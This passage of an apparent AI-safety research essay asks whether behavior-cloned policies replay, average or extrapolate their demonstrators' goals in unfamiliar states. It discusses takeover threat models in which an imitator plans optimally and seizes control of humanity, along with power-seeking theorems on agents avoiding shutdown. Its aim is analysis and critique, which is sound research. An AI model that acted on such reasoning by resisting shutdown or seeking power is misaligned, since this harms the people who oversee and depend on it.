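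The comparison with a table is weaker for harder tasks. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tried a nearest-neighbor policy on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. It succeeded at most 12% of the time, far less often than trained networks. The policy blends the actions of the five nearest recordings, so it differs slightly from the table that He and colleagues propose, and a better measure of similarity might have helped. Still, the result suggests that networks do more than retrieve recorded actions when the task needs precision.

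### What decides between an average and a replay

Averaging and replaying may both be reversion to the optimal constant solution, under different losses. A policy trained with squared error gives one answer per state, and its best constant answer is the mean. The mean of the 30 recorded grasps would end near the middle of the work area, in the square where no cup had ever stood. A diffusion policy learns to generate the recorded sequences themselves. If it ignored its cameras, it would minimize its loss by generating each of the 30 recordings equally often, which would look like replay.

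This is an inference from the definition, since Kang and colleagues did not test diffusion losses. It also fits the cup experiments imperfectly, because it predicts 30 equally common fallbacks, but He and colleagues saw only one or two. Perhaps the remaining camera signal was enough to favor certain recordings.

Averaging can also happen within a single state. If half of the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean of their actions leads straight into it, while a diffusion policy can choose one side. This is the usual argument for diffusion policies, but Pan and colleagues found little sign of the problem in common robot benchmarks, where recordings are so sparse that nearly identical observations rarely come with conflicting actions. On Tool-Hang, replacing each action with the average of 64 samples from the policy lowered its success rate only from 80%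 to 76%. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues likewise find that plain regression remains competitive on standard simulated tasks. They also show that a network whose output changes only gradually with its random input cannot give substantial probability to many widely separated actions, so it may blend them even when trained with a loss that favors distinct recordings.

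Pan and colleagues also tested policies just outside the data by slightly disturbing the demonstrated movements. They measured how far each policy's action was from combinations of the demonstrator's actions in similar states. Policies that generate actions in several steps stayed closer than regression policies did, although both kinds predicted held-out demonstrations about equally well. A simple two-step policy trained with squared error also stayed close. The closeness seems to come from refining the action in steps, with noise added during training and a correct target for each step. Pan and colleagues know of no mechanism that explains this.

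The rest of the architecture also matters. On Tool-Hang, regression succeeded 36% of the time on average with one network design and 64% with another. Chunk length should also affect replay, because a policy that outputs many actions at once can reproduce a whole movement from a single observation. A policy that outputs one action at a time has to work out where it is in the recording at every step, unless it just copies its own last action, as a language model can get stuck repeating a phrase.

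### When a replay looks purposeful

The demonstrators' movements had a purpose, so a fragment of one, such as reaching out, closing the gripper and lifting, can look purposeful wherever it occurs. This makes it hard to infer a clone's goal from watching it, especially if the recorded actions are target positions. Suppose an arm has drifted ten centimeters to the left and then replays a command to go to a certain point. It moves back onto the demonstrated path, which looks like a correction. If the recorded actions were relative movements instead, such as "two centimeters forward", the arm would stay ten centimeters to the left of the path and miss the object it was meant to grasp.

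Purposeful movement in a drifting clone could come from a goal it learned from the demonstrator or from a default. One way to test this is to change the object of the movement and check whether the movement changes too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *LIBERO-PRO* with vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. In one task, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the experimenters removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, it grasped the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks, but mostly failed once objects had moved far enough.

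If a policy can tell that the bottle is gone, grasping at empty space is hard to reconcile with having the goal of putting the bottle in the basket. But a policy that has this goal and can't locate the bottle could make the same mistake. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore test what the models can locate as well as where they reach. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models went almost exclusively to the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

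In π0.5, the internal links between the object's name and the camera image followed the object to its new place, even though the arm usually did not. The experimenters therefore separately blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the action, one through the image, which helps locate the named object, and one directly from the words to the movement. Under a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs without the direct route, because both routes led to the same place.

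With no further training, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised π0.5's success rate on a larger set of moved-object tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Pure replay can't explain this increase. The policy had a stored association between the words and a place, but it also had a working link from the object's current position to the arm, which the association usually overrode. That link is much less than a goal, since a policy can follow an object to a new place without any preference about what happens to it afterwards.

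## The view that a clone carries the demonstrator's goals into new states

If a clone kept acting as its demonstrator would in states the demonstrator never visited, replaying or averaging the demonstrated actions could not easily explain its success. Something in the network would have to connect each new state to the right action, and some writers on AI safety think it would have to resemble the demonstrator's own goal.

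### Predicting someone who has a goal

Wei Dai argued that to predict what a demonstrator with a goal would do in a novel situation, an imitator seemingly has to perform the same sort of computations as an agent with that goal. Dai could not see how else it would make the prediction. Dai was disagreeing with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had given imitation learning as an example of how to build a machine that acts in the world without being directed at a goal. An imitator that can't generalize escapes Dai's argument, but Dai thought it would be more like a tool than an agent.

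In the side room, a person would look for the way back to the dock. A clone could handle this one room with a much simpler rule, such as "after a slip, reverse". That rule fails if the robot slid through two doors or if the way back is blocked. Some simple rules fail in each new layout, and a clone that got out of fifty unfamiliar rooms would probably need something that computes a route from a layout and a destination. So one success hardly supports Dai's argument, but the support grows as the clone succeeds in more kinds of unfamiliar state.

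The argument also covers only what a clone must contain if it predicts well in new states. It doesn't show that clones do predict well there. The cup-grasping policy that He and colleagues trained mostly replayed recordings, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Finding out how often clones recover after a failed action requires measurement.

Shah accepted that an imitation of people would be goal-directed to the extent that people are, but thought a borrowed goal was different in kind. If Shah switches from one aim to another and the machine switches too, then its aim was "whatever Shah wants". Such a machine has less reason to protect itself or gather resources for the original aim. Another commenter, ESRogs, asked what would make the machine switch, since a network trained while Shah pursued the first aim, and then left alone, would presumably keep pursuing it. Shah agreed, and explained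 that the example assumed a system that keeps learning from its demonstrator.

Most clones do not keep learning after training. If the staff stop using the dock, they will drive their robots elsewhere the next morning, but a clone that learned "get to the dock" will still go there.

Shah also doubted that current methods would carry a goal over faithfully. A clone might come across a kind of resource that nobody had during the recordings. A system that can watch or ask its demonstrator might wait for more evidence. Shah wrote that a clone trained with current methods would instead extrapolate somehow, and might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it.

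Another comment in the same discussion was that a person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own objectives, whereas an imitator is only supposed to get better at copying the original person, who has not improved. With more games to learn from and a larger network, a clone of a mediocre chess player should predict that player's moves more accurately, including the blunders. There is no reason to expect it to play like a grandmaster, although that would serve the player's goal of winning much better.

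A clone can play somewhat better than the player it imitates. If the player blunders in 10% of positions, a clone that always picks the most probable move leaves out most of those blunders. It still repeats mistakes that come from a consistent misunderstanding, because a mistake the player makes every time is also the most probable move.

### Actions, goals and competence

The chess clone shows that a goal and the skill to achieve it don't always occur together. A clone might extrapolate the demonstrator's actions, goals or competence, and the recordings often aren't enough to tell which.

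Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Shah, describes a problem with inferring what people want from what they do. The simplest method assumes that people share one goal and pursue it optimally, but people fall short of optimal, and nobody knows exactly how. Suppose a driver passes the dock, stops and turns back. The driver could be clumsily trying to reach the dock or skillfully inspecting the far end of the corridor. An observer can't infer the goal without assuming something about the driver's skill.

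A clone trained on actions doesn't have to identify the demonstrator's goals, but it may have to act on some assumption about them once it leaves the recorded states. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano observes that when a system can't imitate a person exactly, the result depends on how it approximates what it can't match. A designer could have it optimize at the level of outcomes, for example by inferring what the person was trying to achieve, or at the level of actions, by scoring how well they reproduce the intended behavior. Behavior cloning works at the level of actions.

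A few additions to the side-room example distinguish the possibilities. Suppose the robot's input includes a floor plan showing the dock. One of the rooms off the north hall has a back door beside the dock, so the route through that door takes 8 steps, while the corridor route takes 14. The demonstrators never plan that far through unfamiliar rooms, so they would miss the shortcut and go back to the corridor they know. Now suppose the staff sometimes move the dock to the corridor's west end, and the floor plan shows the change.

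| What the clone extrapolates | Dock in its usual place | Dock moved to the west end |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded action | East, into the wall | East, into the wall |
| The goal, with the demonstrators' competence | South, then east to the dock | South, then west to the dock |
| The goal, with greater competence | North, through the back door | By the shortest route to the new place |
| The demonstrators' competence, with the goal "reach the east end" | South, then east to the dock | South, then east to an empty wall |

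The second and fourth robots behave identically while the dock stays in place. They behave differently when it moves, because one has learned the demonstrators' goal and the other something that always coincided with that goal in the recordings.

The more competent robot goes north, as an option-preserving policy would, but for a different reason. Marking the back door as closed on the floor plan would show the difference, because a robot heading for the dock should then go south, while one that prefers open space should still go north. But a person without a floor plan might also go north to look around and work out where they were. A faithful copy of that person would do the same, so an exploratory move is compatible with an extrapolated goal.

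### Whether optimal pursuit is the simpler rule

The third row of the table, in which the clone keeps the goal but plans better than the demonstrator, is the one that worries Krueger. Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, reconstruct the worry in four steps:

1. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would".
2. An imitation learner will therefore find that the simplest description of some of the human actions it has seen is that they accomplish X optimally.
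3. Asked to act in a similar context, it will pursue X optimally and not as a human would.
4. The optimal way to accomplish X typically involves taking control of humanity, so as to direct all resources toward X.

*Imitation Learning Considered Unsafe?* raises only the concern that the network's planning might lack one of the person's limits. But in a later exchange, Krueger wrote that the concern was superhuman planning, because it is presumably simpler under most reasonable assumptions about simplicity. The reconstruction therefore seems fair, at least for the first step.

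An example with invented numbers illustrates when a learner would favor the simpler explanation. Suppose a learner compares two explanations of a driver's choices between a shorter and a longer route. Under the "optimal" explanation, the driver takes the shorter route 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% under the "human" explanation. The "human" explanation takes ten more binary digits to write down, so a learner that halves its initial confidence for every extra digit starts out favoring "optimal" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1.

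Suppose the driver then makes 100 choices and takes the longer route five times. The odds of "human" against "optimal" become

$$\frac{1}{1024}\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.001}\right)^{5}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.999}\right)^{95}\approx 2{,}600$$

Five poor choices are enough to reverse the initial odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of "optimal". If all 100 choices had been optimal, the odds would have risen to about 160,000 to 1. If the two explanations differ only on journeys longer than any recorded, they predict the data equally well, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however many recordings there are.

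Cohen and Hutter's main reply is that one model has to fit the whole dataset. This relies on the first of these cases, since human data are full of suboptimal choices. They also consider a dataset in which every action happens to be optimal, but answer that it is unclear how anyone would build such a dataset, because people generally can't recognize optimal plans.

That answer is convincing for a broad record of human life but much less so for a robot with one job. A program that computes shortest paths can generate as many optimal demonstrations as a designer wants, and a human driver will nearly always take the shortest route down a straight corridor. The robot's data could easily fit the goal "reach the dock optimally", and the learner would have no evidence of how far ahead its demonstrators plan. For a robot with four moves and no way out of the building, this is harmless and probably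 useful. The fourth step of the argument requires a learner with a much wider range of actions, and such a learner would normally have seen a much wider range of human behavior.

Cohen and Hutter also reject the second step because it relies on two incompatible ideas of competence. The first is high-quality, common-sense effort, which is similar enough to the human data that a learner could confuse them. The second is seizing the world's resources just to make sure of the result. No human has ever acted like that in any context, and even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from it. A learner clever enough to carry out the extreme plan should therefore be able to notice the difference.

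They also address a version they don't attribute to Krueger, in which a messy learner settles on an explanation that is close to the right one but slightly wrong. They reply that if a small edit would explain the data better, an advanced algorithm will probably make it. But adding a missing limit won't explain the data better if the recordings include no situation where that limit mattered.

In a related argument, the person Krueger was debating said that a learner should immediately reject the hypothesis that someone is a superhuman planner, whatever the goal, because that person has not taken over the world. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was unsure how decisive it was. Neural networks may not weigh hypotheses so neatly. Krueger imagined training as a series of sudden insights, with memorization of the leftover cases in between. A network might discover planning first and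 only later refine it to include human limits and habits, which would leave a dangerous period when it plans without them.

The table's third row thus depends on how clearly the data shows the demonstrator's limits. If the data often shows people falling noticeably short of the best plan, a good learner should copy the shortfall. It may not do so if the recordings are narrow or training is only partly complete.

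### A planning routine inside the network

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that if a network can simulate people reasoning from ends to means, then the ability to reason that way exists somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument, the danger is that the routine that does this reasoning will identify gaining control over people as the best way to achieve its ends, and will do so.

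Cohen and Hutter say that to predict people, the network needs to simulate human planning, which is decent but a bit lazy. It does not need to simulate planning that uses every resource within reach.

Their other answer concerns what a planning routine does, which is to take in a goal, a list of available actions and a model of how those actions affect the world, and return a plan. Suppose the routine works out how to get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. The routine itself only writes values into memory, so no computers get made unless something sends the emails. It would be dangerous if the network called it with those memory writes as the available actions, because finishing the calculation would then carry out the plan. But a network simulating an office manager would not need to make that call, since the manager's actions are emails and phone calls.

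This is a good reason to doubt that a routine will hijack the network for its own purposes, but it is less reassuring about goals copied from the demonstrator. When the network predicts the manager's next email, the routine's output does help determine what the clone does, and if the clone is an assistant program connected to a mail server, it sends the email. If the routine has a slightly wrong goal, or no limit on how far ahead it plans, the clone will act on that plan through ordinary imitation.

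Cohen and Hutter argue that competence carries over along with the goal in their response to a scenario by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to treat its recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. They point out that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can describe a plot that works in the story, but it would not work in reality even if the character were connected to the internet. An imitator of the author would write the same kind of ineffective plan.

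### Total power as an off-distribution state

In April 2024, when a version of the paper was online, Matthew Barnett objected to how Cohen and Hutter used the premise that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. Barnett argued that this fact reflects what people have been able to do and doesn't show that they would decline such power if they could have it. Barnett wrote that "we have zero data" on how someone would behave after suddenly acquiring it.

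Total power is therefore an off-distribution state whoever the demonstrator is.

Vasco Grilo defended the paper, arguing that extra wealth matters less and less to someone who already has plenty, so most people would not take large risks for power on that scale. Grilo added that people tend to gain power gradually, so a sudden leap would be out of character for a good imitator. Barnett accepted that an imitator would probably avoid large risks as people do, but thought Grilo was still confusing ability with desire, because people gain power slowly only when they can't gain it quickly. When asked, Barnett expected that more than 10% of people would want to take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent if they could.

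The two parts of Cohen and Hutter's premise are not equally well supported. The fact that nobody has gained total control is evidence about human goals and human competence in combination. It supports the safety of a clone that copies both. Such a clone would be safe even if its goals were bad, because it would be no better than people at seizing power. If a clone became much more powerful than its demonstrators, perhaps because someone ran a million fast copies, this evidence would no longer be enough to show that it was safe, and its goals would matter much more. Barnett agrees that imitation learning is likely safe, mainly because of limited power, but considers that a weak basis for safety in the long run.

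The other half is that very few people would accept human extinction. Barnett was "pretty confident" of this too, but insisted that it is an extrapolation. It seems a fairly safe one, since people show their attachment to family and friends throughout ordinary life. It is much harder to extrapolate that an all-powerful person would not oppress anyone, because the nearest cases, rulers with unchecked power over one country, have a poor record.

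Geoffrey Miller added that the outcome depends on whom the machine imitates, since some people want humanity to end. A clone of such a person would be dangerous if it faithfully extrapolated that goal to new states. Cohen and Hutter concede with the words "very few" that such people exist, so the argument depends on choosing demonstrators with some care.

Even a good imitator may not stay safe once a designer builds on it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn about using a predictive policy to restrain a system trained by reinforcement learning.

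### Whether a copy can learn as its demonstrator would

A person who spends a month in an unfamiliar building learns their way around it. To remain faithful for the whole month, a copy of that person has to change as they would. The researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes disagreed in 2025 about whether imitation learning could produce such a copy.

Wyeth argued that imitation may be the easiest route to a machine that shares someone's values. Other designs need a detailed model of the person and must also be made to pursue the values in that model, which is surprisingly hard. An imitator needs only the model, because running it pursues the person's values as the person would, as long as the model stays faithful in new circumstances and over long periods. Wyeth granted that present methods are not faithful enough. But the AI systems Wyeth feared most generalize well to new situations, and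 Wyeth saw no reason for imitation learning to lag far behind if machines gain that ability.

Byrnes saw a reason to think that powerful generalization might come from methods that don't imitate anyone, while imitators remain limited. If no human had ever played the board game Go, an imitator would have nothing to copy, but AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, could still become an expert.

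Byrnes proposed a test using chess ratings. It involves training AlphaZero from scratch to a rating of 2,500, which is grandmaster level, then training an ordinary network on the record of that improvement, freezing it, and having it continue the trend. Byrnes was confident that the frozen network could not reach 3,500, far beyond any human, although AlphaZero could with more self-play. Wyeth thought a future imitation learner could, if it had access to a simulated chessboard and played about as many games as AlphaZero would. Byrnes compared the improvement to a person going from a confused grasp of a new field to real expertise over months or years. The person's brain changes throughout, but a frozen network has to reproduce the effect of those changes with fixed weights.

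One possible solution is to let the network's weights keep changing after training. Byrnes warned that this could remove the reason for trusting the network. For example, a program that learned Pac-Man from players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it went on learning from the game's score. Wyeth instead had in mind a system trained only to imitate people, which would learn new things because they do, and in the way they do.

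Byrnes and Wyeth later agreed in part. Byrnes accepted that if designers could write down a family of learning methods that included the human one, imitation could in principle pick out the right one. The copy would then keep updating its own weights. Whether anyone can write down such a family remains an open question. Wyeth acknowledged that even a good copy might be hard to keep faithful for a thousand years, since no human has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right behavior would be.

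*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth's fuller proposal, describes a more immediate obstacle. The imitator's inputs must contain everything in the outside world that affects what the person does, so that it has to predict only the person. If a driver turns south after hearing a colleague shout, and the recording has no sound, the network must learn to predict the turn from something else, perhaps a mark on the wall. A robot that learned to follow such marks could appear to be heading for the dock until it entered a room that had none.

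## The view that drifting clones tend to keep their options open

People who are lost in a building tend to avoid doors that might lock behind them, whatever they came to do. A clone might similarly keep its options open in unfamiliar states, even if it never learned its demonstrators' goals. On this view, the robot in the side room goes north, to the hall with six rooms.

Most of the support for this view comes from theorems about planning and about reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The theorems rest on counting possible goals. If training leaves a system's goals unsettled, and more of the possible goals lie to the north than to the south or west, the system will more often have a reason to go north. Behavior cloning involves no reward, so it isn't obvious that the counting applies to a clone.

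### The Pac-Man count

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces the game to a single choice. If Pac-Man goes left, the only outcome is that a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either of two outcomes, a cherry or an apple.

Suppose a program gives each of three outcomes a utility, a number that ranks it against the others, and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them. The table shows what three kinds of program do under each assignment. One picks the outcome with the highest utility, one picks the outcome with the lowest, and one picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

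| Death | Cherry | Apple | Picks the highest | Picks the lowest | Picks at random from 3 up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | Survives | Survives half the time |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | Survives | Survives half the time |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | Survives | Survives half the time |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | Survives | Survives half the time |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | Dies | Always survives |
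| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | Dies | Always survives |

The program that picks the highest utility survives in four of the six rows, because the 10 can go to any of three outcomes and Pac-Man is alive in two of them. The program that picks the lowest also survives in four. The random program is never more likely to die than to survive. A theorem that Turner and other colleagues published in 2021 covered only systems that choose optimally. The newer paper extends it to many other ways of choosing, including quite bad ones.

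### Retargetable procedures

The six rows form what Turner and Tadepalli call an orbit, the set of all settings you can get by shuffling the same numbers among the outcomes. A setting can be any parameter θ that controls the choice. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes (here, death) and B the larger (the two fruits), and let p(B|θ) be the probability that the procedure ends up in B given θ.

A procedure is retargetable from A to B if a fixed shuffle of θ reverses its choice whenever it favors A. In Pac-Man, one such shuffle swaps the utilities of death and the cherry, and another swaps death and the apple. Suppose n shuffles work and no two of them ever lead to the same new setting. The counting theorem then gives, for every orbit,

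$$N_{B>A} \;\ge\; n \times N_{A>B}$$

where N with the subscript B>A is the number of settings in the orbit for which p(B|θ) is greater than p(A|θ), and the other N counts the reverse. The proof is short. Each setting that favors A leads to n settings that favor B, and no two of these coincide, so there must be at least n times as many of them. In Pac-Man n is 2, and four settings favor survival against two that favor death.

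The theorem counts settings without establishing how likely each one is. Two-thirds of the settings in the table favor survival, but a designer who chooses the first row gets a Pac-Man that dies every time. Thorstad (2026) raises this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent acts on the values it has, and that we can learn little about what it will do from facts about shuffled versions of those values. The count gives a probability only if the settings are about equally likely.

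Turner and Tadepalli also treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which takes in a parameter and produces a policy. The trained policy is what may seek power, meaning that it takes actions leading to states from which a wide range of rewards would be easy to collect. A clone that has finished training is a single policy with fixed parameters, so it can't be retargeted. The theorem applies to it only if behavior cloning, as a way of producing policies, is retargetable.

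The training process must also be capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches a temple for keys, swords and other items. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards can make it train a policy that leaves. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms as well. If a key earns more reward than a sword, its policy may stay in the first room, where the key is. If the two rewards are swapped, it trains a policy that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. A robot trained only on corridor recordings is more like DQN, since it has had no practice at getting to the hall.

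### Random actions and random outcomes

A procedure can favor the larger set even if its parameter has no effect. If Pac-Man's outcome is drawn uniformly at random from the three, he survives two times in three under every setting. Turner and Tadepalli contrast this with a "stubborn" rule that always makes the same choice. If that choice is death, no shuffle changes it, and the theorem doesn't apply.

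Choosing outcomes at random can lead to very different behavior from choosing actions at random. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions, and "down" descends a ladder. They imagine a version in which every action except "down" is fatal. Most reward functions then favor going down, because all the later outcomes require being alive. But a player who picks the first action at random dies four times out of five.

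The side room gives a similar contrast. Suppose a run can end in eight places: the dock, the stairwell and the six rooms off the hall. A robot that chooses uniformly among these places goes north 75% of the time, because six of the eight lie that way. A robot that chooses uniformly among the four directions, and chooses again whenever it hits the wall to the east, goes north only a third of the time. Adding sixty rooms to the hall would raise the first figure to about 97% without changing the second.

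The first robot is a competent planner with an arbitrary goal, because picking a room at random and then ending up in it requires information about which rooms exist and how to reach them. That isn't noise in any ordinary sense. The deflationary account of drift describes something much closer to the second robot.

Over a longer run, random action can even reduce the robot's options. Suppose the robot can come back out of the hall and its rooms, moves at random until it reaches the familiar corridor, and then drives to the dock as usual. Every trip north eventually brings it back to the side room, where it is as likely to go west as south, so it ends up in the stairwell half the time. The robot that picks an end state at random ends up there one time in eight.

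Finding that drifting clones are noisy would not support the view that they keep their options open. It would count against that view if the noise is in their actions, which are what a policy outputs.

### What could be shuffled in a clone

Two things can vary when someone trains a clone, the recordings and the random starting weights.

A designer could collect recordings that end at any of the eight places, and a good clone would learn to go wherever its demonstrators went. In that sense behavior cloning is retargetable over outcomes, and six of the eight sets of recordings would produce a robot that goes north. But those robots would go north because their demonstrators did. Their recordings include the side room, so they wouldn't be drifting. Once the designer has chosen recordings that end at the dock, the other seven sets don't affect what this clone does.

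Thorstad (2024) calls the general problem "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The theorems provide little information about how people choose the parameter, which they do on purpose. With cloning, the choice is even less like a random draw than with a reward function, since the designer usually starts with a task and then records someone doing it.

The starting weights are a better candidate, because they are random. An ordinary network has one output for each direction, and the initial weights for all four are drawn in the same way. If every recorded action is "east", training treats "north", "south" and "west" alike, so swapping the initial weights for "north" and "south" produces a trained clone with those two outputs swapped. Over many retrainings, each of the three directions must therefore rank highest among them equally often. When such a clone doesn't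 push against the wall, it has a one-in-three chance of going north, regardless of how many rooms lie that way.

This is retargetability over actions, which Turner and Tadepalli list among the cases where their results are less concerning and less useful in practice. They analyzed only planning and reinforcement learning, though they think the theorem might apply in some way to other kinds of training.

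Richer recordings break the symmetry, and so does earlier training in which the words for the directions already had meanings. A clone might then lean north or south, but the starting weights alone are no reason to expect it to lean toward the larger set of outcomes. That would be expected only if the clone had a goal, meaning that the random part of training determined where it was trying to go and it was able to get there.

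### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume a goal from the start. The earlier results cover all possible reward functions, although training rules many of them out. To address this gap, Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the system's behavior during training was optimal.

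One example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both consistent with the training. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained system in a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down for good and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. Some of these states are recurrent, meaning the system can keep returning to them. The system collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect a recurrent state's reward many times.

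Some invented numbers show how the proof works. Suppose each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, shutdown gives a reward of 10, and a certain room gives 1 per step. The robot would reach the room one step later than it could shut down, and it can stay there forever. Staying there is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which adds up to 9. That is less than 10, so the robot should shut down. If the rewards are swapped, shutdown gives 1 and the room gives 10 per step. Staying in the room is then worth 90, so the robot should avoid shutdown.

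The swap changes rewards only in states that training never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar also count the new reward function as training-compatible. With n suitable recurrent states there are n such swaps, and the counting theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favor avoiding shutdown. If the stairwell stands in for shutdown and the robot can settle in any of the six rooms, the fraction is at least six-sevenths, or about 86%. This lower bound rises as the system gives more weight to the distant future, because more recurrent states then qualify.

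Krakovna and Kramar turn this fraction into a probability by assuming that the system learned a goal during training and that the goal is a uniformly random draw from the set. They call both simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them.

### Whether training draws goals evenly

Training doesn't resemble a lottery over goals, because inductive bias favors some ways of extending the recorded behavior over others.

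In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates the point with an unattended pet albino snake that you could steal, kill, use to scare children or leave alone. Nearly everyone would leave it alone, and adding more bad options would hardly change that. But if goals were drawn evenly, a goal that favors leaving the snake alone would be no more likely than the matching goal that favors theft, so the chance of leaving it alone would be at most a half and would fall with each new option. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

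CoinRun is evidence against an even draw from the training-compatible set. In levels where the coin was moved, that set allows any rewards, including a reward for standing in a particular corner. Very few of these rewards would send the agent to the end of the level, but it went there, following a feature that had always accompanied reward in training.

Even a moderate bias toward one end state can reverse the result of counting them. Suppose the robot's goal is to reach one of the eight end states. If all eight are equally likely, it goes north 75% of the time. If training is fifty times as likely to settle on the dock as on any other end state, the chance of going north drops to 6 in 57, or about 11%.

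Thorstad's snake example is less convincing for a small robot policy. He and colleagues trained their cup-grasping policy on only 30 demonstrations, which is hardly enough to learn general features, so its training might well leave unfamiliar states unconstrained. But there is also little reason to think such a policy learned a goal, and Krakovna and Kramar's result applies only to policies that have one. A clone trained broadly enough to acquire goals will usually have learned something about which goals carry over to new states. The option-preserving account therefore applies only to a clone between these two, which has learned a goal that leaves unfamiliar states almost entirely unconstrained.

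Another problem with the counting is that the result depends on how one divides the world into states. In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going in, even if the agent only counts sheep there. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, but that would mean it was a mistake to count states.

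If the stairwell had a hundred identical landings, a robot choosing uniformly among end states would go west 93% of the time. If the six rooms are identical, one could fairly count them as a single outcome. That leaves three outcomes and a one-in-three chance of going north, the same as if the robot picked a direction at random.

This objection is weaker against the claim that the robot will avoid the stairwell than against the claim that it will seek out the hall. A robot whose goal is anywhere else has a reason to stay out of the stairwell, however many landings the stairwell has. It has a reason to prefer the hall only if the rooms differ in ways that matter to its goal.

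A mild preference for open space would not much weaken Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation, either. People also like to keep their options open, and Thorstad points out that valuing options is very different from valuing them enough to disempower humanity.

### When the way back is open

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the system can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. This assumption fails in the side room, because the corridor is one step to the south. It will also fail in most cases of drift, since a drifting clone is at first close to states from its training.

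If a clone can return to the recorded states, it can choose them over the unfamiliar ones. A clone that learned to value the dock can still go there, and shuffling the rewards of the unfamiliar states doesn't change how much it values the dock.

The recordings also give evidence about the unfamiliar states, because the demonstrators drove past the door to the side room every day. If the robot had a goal that valued one of the six rooms well above the dock, the optimal plan would have been to turn off the corridor and go there, so that goal is not training-compatible after all. The swap in the proof is safe when the unfamiliar states can't be reached during training, but it can fail when they are easy to reach from the demonstrators' route.

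Human recordings raise a different problem, because people can act differently in the same state. If a driver sometimes hesitates and sometimes doesn't, both actions can be optimal only if they are exactly equal in value. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, but few interesting goals would make every recorded action optimal. To apply the theorem to clones of people, someone would have to define a looser set that includes goals the demonstrators pursued imperfectly.

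Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, study the milder case in which an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting is moved to a similar one. For policies that are close to optimal, they prove that a small enough change in the setting won't make the agent take longer to shut down. They prove a related result for policies that meet certain conditions, which hold for various models, including language models. They also describe natural cases in which an arbitrarily small change can produce a policy that never shuts down. Early drift is therefore not automatically safe, but in the cases their proofs cover, an agent doesn't suddenly turn toward self-preservation just because a state is new.

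The theorems fit best if a designer trains a large policy on trips to many destinations, the policy learns to plan toward places to which it assigns high value, and someone then installs it in a building with no route back to anywhere from its training. Deployment somewhere new could produce that situation, but a slip in the corridor would not.

### Copied caution

A clone could also keep its options open because its demonstrators did. Human drivers leave room around obstacles and stay away from stairwells. In the corridor, driving east always meant driving toward open floor, so a clone that learned "go toward the most open floor" would fit the recordings perfectly. In the side room, it would go north if the doorway to the hall looked widest.

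Drifting clones seem more likely to keep their options open because they learned to move toward open-looking space than because they pursue goals drawn uniformly at random, since the first explanation requires only a visual habit. But the habit would fail where a space looks open and offers few options, such as an empty closet with a wide doorway. Clones can also learn the opposite habit from their demonstrators, and some cloned cars stop and never restart, which rules out nearly every later outcome.

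### Measuring options

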